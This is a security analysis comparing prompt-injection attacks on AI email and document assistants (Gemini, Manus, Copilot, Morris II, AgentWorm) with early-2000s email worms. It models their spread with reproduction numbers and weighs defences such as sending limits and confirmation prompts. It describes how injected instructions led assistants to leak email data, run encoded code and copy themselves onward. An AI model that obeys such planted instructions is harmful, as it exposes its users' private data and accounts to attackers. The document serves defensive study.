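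Gemini has a main model that plans the work and several agents, each with tools for one service, such as Gmail or the calendar. As safeguards, Google let only the main model start an agent and kept each agent's working text private except for its final output. But when a user asks about recent emails, the Gmail agent's output includes their subject lines, so the instruction injected in a subject line reached the main model as part of a legitimate result.

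The theft then took two turns of the conversation:

1. The user asked Gemini about their emails. Following the injected instruction, Gemini listed some messages and added a web address containing the subject of an email from a sender the attacker had chosen.
2. The user said thanks. The instruction had made this the signal to continue, so Gemini opened the address in the phone's web browser. The attacker's server logged the request and with it the subject line.

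Splitting the attack over two turns bypassed the rule against one agent starting another. The main model started the second agent, as Google intended, but on a stranger's instruction.

The user in this attack asked about their mail and said thanks, as people often do, but never opened the email. Nassi and colleagues considered calling this "1-click", because the user has to do something, and "0-click", because the user would do it anyway, before settling on "1/2-click". EchoLeak had a similar trigger but needed only one routine request.

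The experiment used a single subject line, sent from the researchers' own account. An attacker could do more than that result suggests, because opening applications on an Android phone gave access to tools outside Google's assistant. The researchers used another email to make Gemini start Zoom and stream video from the user's camera. They used calendar invitations to open the windows and turn on the boiler in an apartment. They also outlined a version of the attack that would email itself to the user's contacts.

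One risk analysis rated 10 of 14 threats as high risk or worse. Those ratings assume that the attack is easy to prepare and that people often ask an assistant about their mail. Both assumptions seem reasonable for early 2025, when an attacker needed little more than the victim's email address.

The researchers reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025. In its reply, printed in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a working product. Google added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected instructions. It said these protections reached all users before the paper came out.

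### Encoded text that ran as code in Manus

Manus is an AI agent that can perform tasks on a server, including writing and running programs. Users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported in October 2026 on a test by the security company Salt Labs.

Salt Labs first sent an email with an injected instruction hidden in it. Manus identified the instruction as malicious and told the user. But the researchers concluded from Manus's response that it had already begun to follow the instruction when a security check stopped it, and that it "wasn't treating the email as passive data".

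They then tried to find text that the check would not recognize in time. After some failures, they sent a simple JavaScript statement in an unusual encoding. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to display it, but decoding this encoding meant running the code, so the statement ran on the server. Manus warned the user only after the statement had run.

This is close to the problem Freed and Borenstein described in 1996 with PostScript, where a program had to run the file to show the page. It also resembles ILOVEYOU, except that in Manus the model determined what to do with the text, and the user did not have to approve the step. The remedy for ILOVEYOU was to turn off the interpreter, but doing that here would stop Manus from running code, which is part of what people use it for.

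The code ran on a server, not on the user's computer, which protects the user's disk. How much harm an attacker could do would depend on what that server process could reach, such as the accounts connected to the agent. Salt Labs' statement was only a test. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty program, which pays researchers for such reports, and said the flaw no longer works.

Two other demonstrations suggest how far an attacker might get. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* shows that an injected instruction could make Manus open part of its machine to the internet without asking anyone. In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, which covers an assistant that works inside the web browser, an instruction hidden in an email let an attacker run JavaScript, steal data and finally take over the user's accounts.

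### Injected instructions in real mail

Researchers developed EchoLeak, the Gemini attack and the Manus attack. Criminals have also begun to put injected instructions in their emails, but there is little evidence of how often they do this or how well it works.

The clearest example is a phishing campaign analyzed by the email security company Barracuda. Barracuda published its analysis on October 7, 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine summarized it. The sample email looked like internal correspondence and targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant. It carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message, and opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware. The email also contained a hidden instruction that could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary.

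This attack requires only that the assistant give bad advice and that the user act on it with a click, as users did in 2000. The assistant needs no tools and does not have to leak anything. Melissa and ExploreZip gained trust by arriving from an acquaintance. Here, the recommendation would come from the user's own assistant, which may be more persuasive than a stranger's email.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add an urgent task to the assistant's summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would send money to the attacker.

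Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The hidden instruction shows what the senders wanted, but not whether an assistant obeyed it or anyone lost money. Barracuda and Proofpoint sell protection against such mail, so they can see attacks early and have a commercial reason to publicize them.

Reports of hidden text in phishing emails can be misleading, because the text often has another target:

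- Some of it is harmless padding. Cyber Daily reported Barracuda's finding that attackers hide stories or project notes in an email to dilute the words that scanners look for. This text contains no instruction.
- Some of it addresses the security software. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* describes research by Sublime Security on hidden instructions intended to make AI mail filters classify a scam as safe. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, covers a possible earlier case, a phishing campaign apparently aimed at automated security analysis.

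An instruction to a mail filter is still an indirect prompt injection. If the filter follows it, a bad email gets through, whereas an inbox assistant that follows one may search the mailbox or send something.

Injected instructions can also be visible. EchoLeak's were disguised as business text, and Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reported another deception that needed no hidden text. A count of emails with hidden text would therefore miss some attacks and include some emails that are not attacks on assistants.

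More attempts seem likely. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. The number of possible targets is also growing. TechRadar cites a 2026 survey by the company Menlo that found 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email. On October 12, Malwarebytes published a further warning, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026).

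The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none. People noticed ILOVEYOU because it flooded their mail servers and ruined their pictures, and CERT/CC could count the reports. Someone whose assistant leaks a document through an image may see nothing to report. The company that runs the assistant has a better chance of finding traces on its servers, so Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than the lack of user reports.

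François Deruty of the security company Sekoia told Clubic in October 2026 that defences had adapted since EchoLeak but the principle behind it still held (*Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*).

The table gives the answers to the five questions for the three demonstrations and for Barracuda's sample.

| | EchoLeak | Gemini subject line | Manus | Barracuda's phishing sample |
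|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the message carry? | Instructions disguised as business text | An instruction in the subject line | A script in an unusual encoding | A hidden instruction for the assistant and a password-protected attachment for the person |
| What interprets it? | The language model, then the program that displays its answer | The language model, then the phone's web browser | The language model, then a JavaScript interpreter on a server | The language model, then the person who reads its summary |
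| What triggers it? | A question to Copilot that retrieves the email | A question about email, then a word of thanks | The agent's attempt to decode the email | The assistant's summary, then the person's decision to open the attachment |
| Whose authority does it use? | The user's access to company mail and files | The user's, including Gmail and the right to open applications on the phone | That of the agent's process on the server | The user's, once the summary has persuaded them |
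| How does it leave or spread? | Data in the address of an image | Data in the address of a web page | Nothing left in the test | Stolen login details or malware, if the person opens the attachment |
| Who has used it? | Researchers; Microsoft reported no victims | Researchers, on their own accounts | Researchers | Criminals, on an unknown scale |

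## How email worms and injected instructions spread

Melissa and ILOVEYOU caused so much trouble because each infected computer emailed the worm to others. Epidemiologists measure this kind of growth by the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. The same number can be calculated for an email worm and, more roughly, for an injected instruction that an assistant copies into outgoing mail.

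### The reproduction number of an email worm

For a worm that mails itself, the reproduction number is

R = *k* × *q* × *c*

where *k* is the number of copies each victim's computer sends, *q* is the chance that a copy is activated, for example by a double-click, and *c* is the share of recipients with vulnerable software. (The letters are unrelated to the *q* and *c* in the similarity formula above.) Software counts towards *c* only if the worm can both run on it and send from it. For ILOVEYOU, that meant Windows with Outlook.

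A worm spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. If R is 2, the tenth round of infection adds about 1,000 victims for each original one. If R is 0.8, each original victim leads to only 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 victims in total, including the first. A worm that sends 50 copies, as Melissa did from a computer with one address book, therefore grows once *q* × *c* exceeds 2%. If half the recipients had the right software, R would reach 1 when one in 25 of that half opened the document and allowed its macros.

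Each kind of fix mainly lowers one of the three factors. The table starts from a hypothetical worm with *k* = 50, *q* = 10% and *c* = 60%, which gives R = 3.

| Fix | Factor it lowers | Invented effect | New R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on sending, or on programs' access to the address book | *k* | 10 copies instead of 50 | 0.6 |
| Warnings, blocked attachments, no automatic execution | *q* | Half as many copies activated | 1.5 |
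| Patches, or removing the interpreter | *c* | Three in four vulnerable computers fixed | 0.75 |

Because the factors multiply, two weak fixes can together stop a worm that neither would stop alone. Halving both *q* and *c* here reduces R to 0.75. The formula also helps explain why worms that ran when a message was previewed lasted so long. With *q* close to 100% and *k* at 50, the worm keeps growing as long as more than 2% of recipients lack the patch.

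R is an average, so a worm can die out early by chance even when R is above 1. Zou, Towsley and Gong, in *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense of Internet Email*, give the chance that the worm infects nobody else as (1 − *p*)^*m*, where *m* is the number of copies the first victims send and *p* is the probability that each recipient opens one. With 50 copies and a 4% chance that each is opened, R is 2, but the worm still has a 13% chance of infecting nobody else.

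### Highly connected mailboxes

The formula treats all mailboxes alike and assumes that every copy reaches someone new. Real address books overlap, and some are much larger than others.

Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, reconstructed the network formed by the address books on a large university's computer system. They included only the 16,881 users who had read their mail in the previous 90 days and ignored addresses outside that group. Only about a quarter of these users had an address book, and the average across all of them was 3.4 addresses per user. R is therefore about 3.4 in the worst case, where every recipient activates every copy, and a worm could grow within the university once *q* × *c* exceeded roughly 30%. About 54% of the users were at risk in an epidemic.

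The average number of correspondents understates the risk, because a worm's copies tend to arrive at well-connected mailboxes. In an invented example, nine mailboxes in ten have 5 correspondents and one in ten has 95, for an average of 14. But about two-thirds of links lead to the well-connected mailboxes, so a copy that follows a random link reaches a mailbox with 66 correspondents on average. Newman and colleagues found a similar tendency at the university, where people with large address books also appeared in many other people's.

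Zou and colleagues simulated an email worm spreading through three networks, each with 100,000 mailboxes that had eight links on average. The simulated users opened the worm's attachment about half the time. In one network, the best-connected mailbox had 1,833 links, while in the other two the links were spread fairly evenly. The worm spread much faster in the uneven network because it soon reached the best-connected mailboxes, which sent out far more copies than the rest.

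They considered the uneven network more realistic because of mailing lists, which the university study had left out. A worm that finds a list's address on a computer can in effect reach everyone on the list. They examined more than 800,000 Yahoo! groups, which ranged from 4 to over 100,000 members.

If a few mailboxes cause most of the spread, protecting those should help most. At the university, protecting the 10% of users with the largest address books would have made an epidemic negligible, while protecting users at random achieved little. In Zou and colleagues' uneven network, protecting the most connected 5% of users removed more than half the links and slowed the worm considerably. About 29% of users had to be protected to break the network into separate pieces.

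The share of mailboxes that administrators need to protect also depends on where the worm finds addresses. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, by Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, compares the university's address books with a network of people at a company who had recently exchanged email. In the second network, administrators would have had to protect 87% of the mailboxes. ILOVEYOU used address books, but Klez spread over a network more like the second. In *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks*, Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt (2002) found a more uneven pattern in another set of email traffic, which suggests that no single percentage fits every organization.

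Balthrop and colleagues therefore favored limiting how fast any computer can contact new machines, which works on a network of any shape. Nimda tried to contact about 400 new web servers a second, while a normal computer contacts one or fewer. A limit of one per second would have slowed that part of its spread 400-fold, from a day to more than a year, giving people time to write and install patches. Without those patches, the worm would still have spread.

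An assistant that answers a company's customer mail would have a highly connected mailbox, since it reads and replies to messages from thousands of strangers. It would be sensible to protect that mailbox first.

### Retrieved, followed and copied onward

Once a worm like ILOVEYOU runs, the computer carries out its steps as written. An injected instruction has more chances to fail. The assistant's software has to retrieve the message, the model has to follow the instruction, and the model has to copy it into outgoing mail completely enough for it to work again. If *r*, *f* and *o* are the chances of these three steps, each given that the previous one succeeded, then *q* = *r* × *f* × *o* and

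R = *k* × *r* × *f* × *o* × *c*

Here *k* is the number of copies a hijacked assistant sends, and *c* is the share of recipients whose assistant is vulnerable to the same attack.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a hijacked assistant sends 40 copies of an injected instruction, 40% of recipients have a susceptible assistant, and the model follows the instruction 30% of the time and copies it intact in half of those cases.

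- **Below 1:** The assistant searches the mailbox only when the user asks something, and retrieves 5% of the copies. R = 40 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.
- **Above 1:** The assistant reads mail as it arrives, and 90% of the copies reach the model. R = 40 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.16.

The model is equally easy to fool in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from when the software gives it the mail. If the second assistant had to ask before sending and users approved one copy in four, R would drop to 0.54.

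A single R can be misleading when assistants differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two groups of agents. Neither group can sustain an outbreak by itself, but each also infects the other, and the combined reproduction number is 1.092. In a simpler case, if every victim produces 0.6 new victims in its own group and 0.5 in the other, the total is 1.1. A company that measured only the spread among its own assistants could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe. In Matsuoka's example, isolating agents from outside systems and limiting what they can store lowers the combined number to 0.381.

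### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) measured several of these chances for a worm they called Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. They wrote their own email assistant for the experiment and did not attack any commercial product.

The worm is an injected, self-copying prompt with three parts. One is a jailbreak that gets the model to obey the other two, which are instructions to repeat the whole prompt in its output and to collect private details from the other emails in the context window. The resulting email contains both the private details and the prompt, which can then infect the next assistant that reads it.

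Morris II travels in replies and new messages that users are sending anyway, so it spreads only to the people those users are writing to. The private details it carries go to them and not to the attacker. Melissa leaked documents in much the same way.

#### How often it was retrieved and copied

The experiment used mail from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails are a standard research dataset. The researchers picked 100 emails for each employee and added the worm. They then had Gemini 1.5 Flash write new emails from a subject line, expand drafts and answer received mail, running each task 1,000 times.

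When the software supplied 20 stored emails as context, about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts contained both a copy of the worm and some private information. The rate was lower for new emails written from a subject line. The worm began with a Wikipedia paragraph about Enron, and the subject lines didn't contain the company's name, so the search found the worm less often.

At 20%, one in five messages that the user writes with the assistant carries a copy of Morris II. If every recipient had the same susceptible assistant, R would reach 1 after five messages to different people. If only one in four had it, R would reach 1 after 20 messages, which is not many for an office worker.

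The retrieval behind this figure was probably too easy. The software retrieved twenty emails, a fifth of each test mailbox, so a random selection would have included the worm about 20% of the time. In a mailbox of 20,000 emails, the worm would have to outrank far more messages to be retrieved. Other tests also suggest that retrieval was a weak step. With 70% of the mailbox supplied, the software retrieved the worm 77% of the time when it began with the Enron paragraph, but only 19.5% of the time when it began with a general greeting.

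The experiment also assumed that the model's output was sent. A real user might notice a block of strange instructions and a list of private details in a draft and delete them. But the researchers counted only word-for-word copies, and a slightly altered copy might also have worked.

#### Twenty hops and four models

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the text survived repeated copying by arranging the employees in 50 random orders and passing the worm along each one. The output from one mailbox became the incoming email for the next, for 20 hops. They assumed in this test that the software always retrieved the worm.

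The worm copied itself and extracted private data more than 90% of the time up to the 11th hop. By the 20th hop, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the context window. The worm's text gradually changed because a model's output varies from run to run. A computer normally copies a macro exactly, so copying did not make Melissa less effective.

The researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using ten emails as context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% by the 20th hop. Newer models have superseded all four, so we can't infer from these rates how often a current assistant would follow and copy such an instruction.

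Copying also lets a defender detect the worm by comparing the model's output with its input. The researchers built a filter that does this, called the Virtual Donkey. In their tests, it caught every copy of the worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless outputs. Such a filter lowers *o* in the formula.

### Copilot for Word

In July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published a self-copying attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's assistant for writing and editing documents. It is the nearest modern relative of a macro virus, since both spread through ordinary office documents. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes how it works:

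1. The attacker puts instructions into a Word document as tiny white text on a white background.
2. A user has Copilot draft or edit something with that document as source material. Copilot may also find the document by itself while searching the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage.
3. Copilot removes the formatting before the model reads the text, so the hidden instructions look the same to the model as everything else.
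4. The model follows them. In Måløy's demonstration, it halved the financial figures in a report and copied the hidden instructions into the new document.
5. Someone uses the new document as source material with Copilot, and the process repeats.

The spread continues even if someone deletes the original file. A template would be an especially effective carrier, since people make many documents from one. In *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Joos (2026) gives the example of a market analysis from the internet that corrupts one financial report, which then infects others.

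Concept also depended on people sharing infected files, but its macro ran as soon as someone opened one. According to Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, opening or sharing Måløy's document was not shown to activate the instruction. Someone has to use the document with Copilot, which should slow the spread. The reproduction number would be the average number of further documents that each infected document passes the instruction to, but we can't calculate it because the published accounts give no success rates.

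Måløy's result is stronger evidence than Morris II in one respect, because he used a commercial product. The attack also still worked after Microsoft tried to fix it, including by switching to a newer model in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, wrote that he had often seen instructions hidden in white text, but that this was the first attack he had seen that was designed to copy them onward.

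Måløy has also shown that hidden instructions in outside emails could make Outlook's Copilot insert internal material into replies to the attacker, as iTnews reported. The reported attack did not copy itself, but an instruction that can insert internal material might also be able to insert a copy of itself, which would bring the method back to email.

### Agents that message each other

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and connect to messaging services. An incoming message gets the agent to write the attacker's instructions into a configuration file. The agent loads this file at the start of every session, much as Word loads Normal.dot, and then passes the instructions to other agents in shared chats.

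Across 2,250 trials with five models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. It spread over as many as five hops, and the chains ended mostly because the models garbled the text as they passed it on. Zha and Wang (2026) faced the same problem in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* because agents often summarize or reword messages. They used language models to search for wording that would survive these changes, and got a worm across three hops between different agent programs. Paraphrasing therefore lowers *o*, but an attacker who prepares for it can offset some of the reduction.

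These agents write and send messages by themselves, so the results apply best to inbox assistants that can do the same. Such a worm would have fewer opportunities to spread through an assistant that only drafts text for the user to send.

### Laboratory results and real outbreaks

Melissa and ILOVEYOU caused real outbreaks, but the public evidence of injected instructions copying themselves comes from tests. Cohen and colleagues ran Morris II in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues used closed test networks, as did Zha and Wang. Måløy's attack worked on a real product, but the security company Gridinsoft found no evidence in Måløy's report of attacks on real organizations.

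Brodt and colleagues list another self-replicating attack from January 2026, Zombie Agent, which reaches ChatGPT through a received email or file. Zombie Agent shows that self-copying is not limited to Word or the researchers' own programs, but it is not evidence of an outbreak.

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026, and distinguished controlled tests from real incidents. The real incidents included both worms that spread through software packages and agents that published packages themselves. He found no public case of the complete attack he studied, in which instructions lie dormant in many agents and later trigger coordinated damage.

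The lack of reported outbreaks is somewhat better evidence here than for data theft, because a worm leaves copies in many mailboxes, where any recipient or mail provider might find one. Hidden text makes discovery less likely, and a small outbreak inside one company could still go unreported.

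## Warnings, blocked attachments and limits on sending

Microsoft changed Outlook twice in response to email worms, in 1999 and in June 2000, a month after ILOVEYOU. KC Lemson tested both changes and described them in the history Microsoft published.

### The warning of 1999

After Melissa and ExploreZip, the Outlook team believed that many users did not realize how dangerous an attachment could be. Its first patch therefore showed a warning when someone tried to open certain file types. According to Microsoft's *Outlook E-mail Attachment Security Update*, the warning said that the file might contain a virus, that the user should be "very certain" it was safe, and that they had to save it to disk before opening it. Saving an infected file did not clean it, so the extra step only gave the user another chance to reconsider.

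When ILOVEYOU arrived at Microsoft, Lemson kept every copy she received and checked which version of Outlook had sent it. Many came from colleagues who had the patch, so she concluded that the warning had not worked.

Her count is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes only people who ran the worm and leaves out anyone the warning stopped. It is also unclear whether the warning appeared for ILOVEYOU, which was a .vbs file, so some of Lemson's colleagues may never have seen it. Microsoft's page on the patch lists .vbs among the types that trigger the warning, but later says the patch does not affect .vbs files. Mosher (2000), in *Outlook Tips and Techniques*, wrote that the Outlook 97 patch did not cover them and that a later service release for Office 2000 did. According to Sophos' *ILOVEYOU the Love Bug virus 20 years on*, Outlook at the time ran an attached script after a double-click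 without any warning.

In a later Microsoft post, *Human nature and email attachment security*, Lemson recalled colleagues who saved an .exe file to disk, as the patch required, and then ran it. This is a clearer example of people getting past the warning because the patch did cover .exe files, although she was writing from memory and did not name the virus. In Microsoft's *Attachment Security, Part Deux*, she wrote that she had come to think most users don't read dialog boxes.

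### The three restrictions of June 2000

Lemson's team divided the problem into three parts: users could run the attached file, the virus could then collect addresses from Outlook, and it could use Outlook to send copies of itself. The Outlook E-mail Security Update restricted each one separately.

The first restriction sorted attachments by file extension. Outlook left "Level 1" files in the message but did not let the user open, save, print or delete them. Microsoft's *OL2000*, a support article on the update, lists 38 such types, including programs, scripts, shortcuts and screen savers. Users had to save "Level 2" files to disk before opening them, as under the 1999 patch. The Level 2 list was empty by default, but an administrator could add types to it. Lemson's team expected some customers to use it for ZIP archives.

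Word documents were on neither list, so users could still receive and open a document carrying Melissa. The update relied on its other two restrictions, together called the Object Model Guard, against worms of that kind. The object model is the set of commands through which other programs control Outlook.

The guard displayed a prompt when a program tried to read addresses. It had to cover more than the address book, because addresses also appear in the sender and recipient fields of stored messages, in quoted replies and in search results. The user could refuse, allow the request once or allow access for up to ten minutes. *Code Security Changes in Outlook 2007* (Gregg, 2006) explains that a timed approval applied to every program using the object model, not just the one that had asked. If the user approved timed access for a phone's synchronization program, a worm running during that time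 could read the addresses too.

The guard also displayed a prompt each time a program tried to send a message, and the button to allow it did not work for the first five seconds. Lemson explained that the delay would slow down even a virus that could press the button itself. At five seconds each, 1,000 messages would take at least 83 minutes, whereas ILOVEYOU could send that many before the user understood what was happening.

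However, the delay applied once per message, regardless of the number of recipients. Melissa addressed a single message to 50 entries in an address book. Once a similar worm had permission to read the addresses, it would have needed only one approval to send to all of them. Before the update, companies commonly defended against Melissa by putting 50 dummy entries at the top of their address lists.

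### Broken add-ins and angry customers

Microsoft (2000) announced the update on May 15 and called it an "unprecedented step" because it limited functions that customers used. Companies had built thousands of programs on Outlook's commands, and the guard could not identify which programs were harmless.

Mosher advised companies to delay installing the update until they knew how it would affect their own software. The update would cripple or alter many of the several hundred Outlook add-ins, and it completely broke a Word feature that passed a document from one colleague to the next. Outlook 2000 users could remove the update only by uninstalling and reinstalling Outlook or the whole Office suite. In a support article, Microsoft warned that programs for synchronizing handheld devices might stop working, and that users would lose access to blocked file types already in their mailboxes. It also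 said that "digital dashboards", web pages that displayed Outlook data, failed if the user answered No to a prompt.

The first test version gave administrators little or no control over the settings, and Lemson recalled a "huge backlash". The team then added those controls. Slepner (2000) reported in *Outlook Security Update Now Available* that the released version let administrators choose which attachments to allow and how the prompts behaved. These choices required Exchange, Microsoft's mail server for organizations. Home users and small offices without Exchange had to accept every restriction or skip the update.

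Some of Outlook's most experienced outside users called it the "HELL patch" and made badges decorated with flames. A few years later, Lemson could not imagine a customer running without some form of attachment blocking. Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook* called blocking one of the most effective deterrents against viruses spread by email. By then, Outlook blocked 71 file types. People had found other ways to exchange programs, and few needed to receive them by email anyway.

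The prompts did not last as well. In Outlook 2007, according to Gregg, they stopped appearing by default if the computer was running up-to-date antivirus software. Microsoft made the change to avoid "overwhelming" users with warnings and to help developers whose programs had been triggering them. On those computers, Outlook relied on the antivirus software to recognize malicious programs.

### Ways around the restrictions

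The file-type list depended on the file's name. Microsoft's own help page suggested that a sender could get a blocked file through by compressing it or renaming it with a harmless extension such as .doc. The recipient would then extract it or change the name back. An attacker could ask the recipient to do the same. The Bagle worm came in a password-protected ZIP archive, with the password in the message. The recipient had to open the archive, type the password and run the program, and enough people did so for the worm to spread. Barracuda's phishing sample of 2026 used the same method.

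Worms could also avoid the guard, because it controlled only some of the ways to send mail from a computer. For developers who wanted to avoid the prompts, *Microsoft Outlook 2002 Developer Security Overview* (Cornell, 2002) pointed to another library for sending mail, included in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. A worm could also carry its own mail program. Lemson's team held a contest to write programs that would send mail to a manager without using Outlook. Hers took about ten minutes and 11 lines of code. The winning program signed up for a webmail account by itself and sent the message from there.

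The team had expected virus writers to find other routes, and it aimed to stop them from using Outlook. Once malicious code is running on a computer, it can search stored files for addresses and connect to a mail server directly. Lemson therefore considered it more important to prevent the code from running and to restrict which computers could use a company's mail servers.

### Infections before and after the update

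If the update had stopped email worms in general, their number should have fallen after 2000. Two sets of figures cover the period. ICSA Labs, a security testing firm, surveyed organizations about infections on their computers. Stanford University's *The Prevalence of Computer Viruses* (2000) reproduces the survey results up to early 2000, and InternetNews' *Study* and TechSpot's *Virus attacks up 50 per cent* give the results for 2003 and 2004. MessageLabs, which scanned email for other companies, measured the share of messages that carried a virus. Its figures appear in The Register's *Home user insecurity spurs email virus growth in 2002* (2002) and Help Net Security's *Email Attacks Get Personal*.

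| Year | Infections per 1,000 computers per month (ICSA Labs) | Emails carrying a virus (MessageLabs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 10 | |
| 1997 | 21 | |
| 1998 | 32 | |
| 1999 | 80 | |
| 2000 | 91 | 1 in 790 |
| 2001 | | 1 in 380 |
| 2002 | | 1 in 202 |
| 2003 | 108 | 1 in 33 |
| 2004 | 116 | 1 in 16 |

The ICSA Labs figures for 1996 to 2000 cover only January and February of each year, so the last of them predates both ILOVEYOU and the update. Infections grew ninefold from early 1996 to early 2000, then rose by less than a fifth by 2003. InternetNews also reported a slowdown, but it put annual growth before 2000 at 12%, while ICSA Labs' own numbers work out to about 74%.

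Infected mail became about 50 times as common between 2000 and 2004, with no sudden drop after the update. MessageLabs found 23,290 viruses in May 2000, the month of ILOVEYOU, and 30,678 that October, according to The Register's *Virus infection rates soar*.

The two trends are compatible. A few infected computers can send an enormous amount of mail. In its headline, The Register also blamed the growth in 2002 on poorly protected home users, whereas ICSA Labs surveyed medium and large organizations. These organizations seem to have become better at stopping the viruses that reached them. In 2003 they reported 201 virus encounters and 108 infections per 1,000 computers per month. In 2004 encounters nearly doubled to 392, but infections rose only to 116.

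We can't tell from these figures how much of that improvement came from the Outlook update. Companies were also buying antivirus software and filtering mail before it reached users, and they installed the update at different times or not at all. Worms also changed, and by 2003 many carried their own mail engine. Larry Bridwell, who worked on the ICSA Labs survey, said that companies could have prevented most of that year's trouble by stopping executable attachments from entering their networks. Evidently, many companies still weren't blocking these attachments three years after Outlook began doing so.

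The best case for the update is that, on a patched computer, a user could not open ILOVEYOU from the message, and the worm could not send itself through Outlook without the user noticing. Worms that used neither a blocked file type nor Outlook's commands could still spread.

### No file type to block

A list of dangerous file types would do little to protect an inbox assistant. Outlook could block .vbs files because the file extension determined which program would interpret them, and few people needed to receive scripts by email. An injected instruction is usually plain text or HTML, like the rest of the mail, so blocking those types would leave the assistant with nothing to read.

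An administrator could instead restrict messages by sender, keeping mail from unknown outsiders out of the model's context window unless the user asks about a particular message. This would resemble Level 2, since the user could still reach the material with an extra step. It would have made EchoLeak harder, because that attack relied on Copilot retrieving a stranger's email when the user asked an unrelated question.

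A rule that excludes messages from strangers would fail when a message came from a trusted account that someone had taken over, or from a colleague whose assistant was already passing on an injected instruction. Melissa and ExploreZip also arrived from people the recipient knew. A company that wants an assistant to answer new customers could not use such a rule.

### Limits on an assistant's tools

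The restriction on sending transfers much better to inbox assistants. Because the software around the model carries out every tool call, ordinary code can check an email's recipient and text and refuse to send it. This check does not depend on the model recognizing the injected instruction.

It can also be stronger than the Object Model Guard, because a worm on a Windows computer was a running program that could bypass Outlook and make its own network connection. An injected instruction can use only the routes the assistant's software provides. If the assistant can run code, as Manus can, this advantage largely disappears, because the instruction may be able to create a new route.

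The strictest limit is to give the assistant no tool for sending email. That would not have stopped EchoLeak or the attacks on Gemini and Superhuman, none of which sent data out by email. The software therefore has to control every way data can leave. Lemson's team similarly found that blocking one way of sending was not enough.

Another option is to let the assistant send only to approved recipients, such as people inside the company or those already in the conversation. A stranger could then no longer get the assistant to send documents to a new address. But a reply would still reach an attacker who is already in the conversation, and an instruction that copies itself could still spread among approved colleagues.

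For such a worm, a cap on recipients is more useful than a delay. In the earlier invented example of an assistant that reads mail as it arrives, each compromised assistant sent 40 copies, for a reproduction number of 2.16, or 0.054 per copy. A limit of 18 recipients would reduce that to 0.97, just low enough for the outbreak to die out. The limit would have to cover everything the compromised assistant sends until someone cleans it up. A limit of 18 a day would not be enough, because the total would pass 18 on the second day. A five-second delay between messages would slow the worm but would not reduce the number of copies if the assistant kept running.

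A milder limit is to let the assistant write drafts but leave sending to the user. This prevents silent, rapid sending, but the user still has to notice what is wrong with a draft. Måløy's attack on Outlook's Copilot put internal material into replies to the attacker. A user who read the draft closely might have caught it, but much of the appeal of drafting features is that people don't have to write or check every sentence.

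#### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison calls the combination behind such leaks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents the leak.

Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, or can change things or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting mail or changing a calendar. If a task needs all three, Meta wants the agent to be supervised, either by a person or through some other reliable check.

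A normal inbox already contains both private data and text from strangers, so an assistant with full access to it has used up its two properties. The rule leaves roughly three designs:

- The assistant reads the whole mailbox and answers the user's questions, but cannot send anything, load outside images or change anything.
- It can search private mail and send messages, but the software shows it only content from sources the company trusts.
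- It reads and answers mail from strangers, but has no access to the rest of the mailbox or to internal files. A company might use this design for customer enquiries.

Each of these designs removes something users might want, as the 2000 update did. The first also doesn't protect the user from a false summary, such as the one Barracuda's phishing sample was written to produce.

The second design depends on an accurate list of trusted sources, much as Internet Explorer depended on its controls being correctly marked as safe. Even a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message, and the software would have to treat the forwarded text as untrusted although it came from an approved address.

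### Asking the user first

The obvious way to keep all three properties is to ask the user before each sensitive action. Google added more of these confirmation prompts to Gemini after Nassi and colleagues reported their attack. A prompt that names the action and waits for an answer does more than the 1999 attachment warning, but the user still has to recognize a bad request among many good ones.

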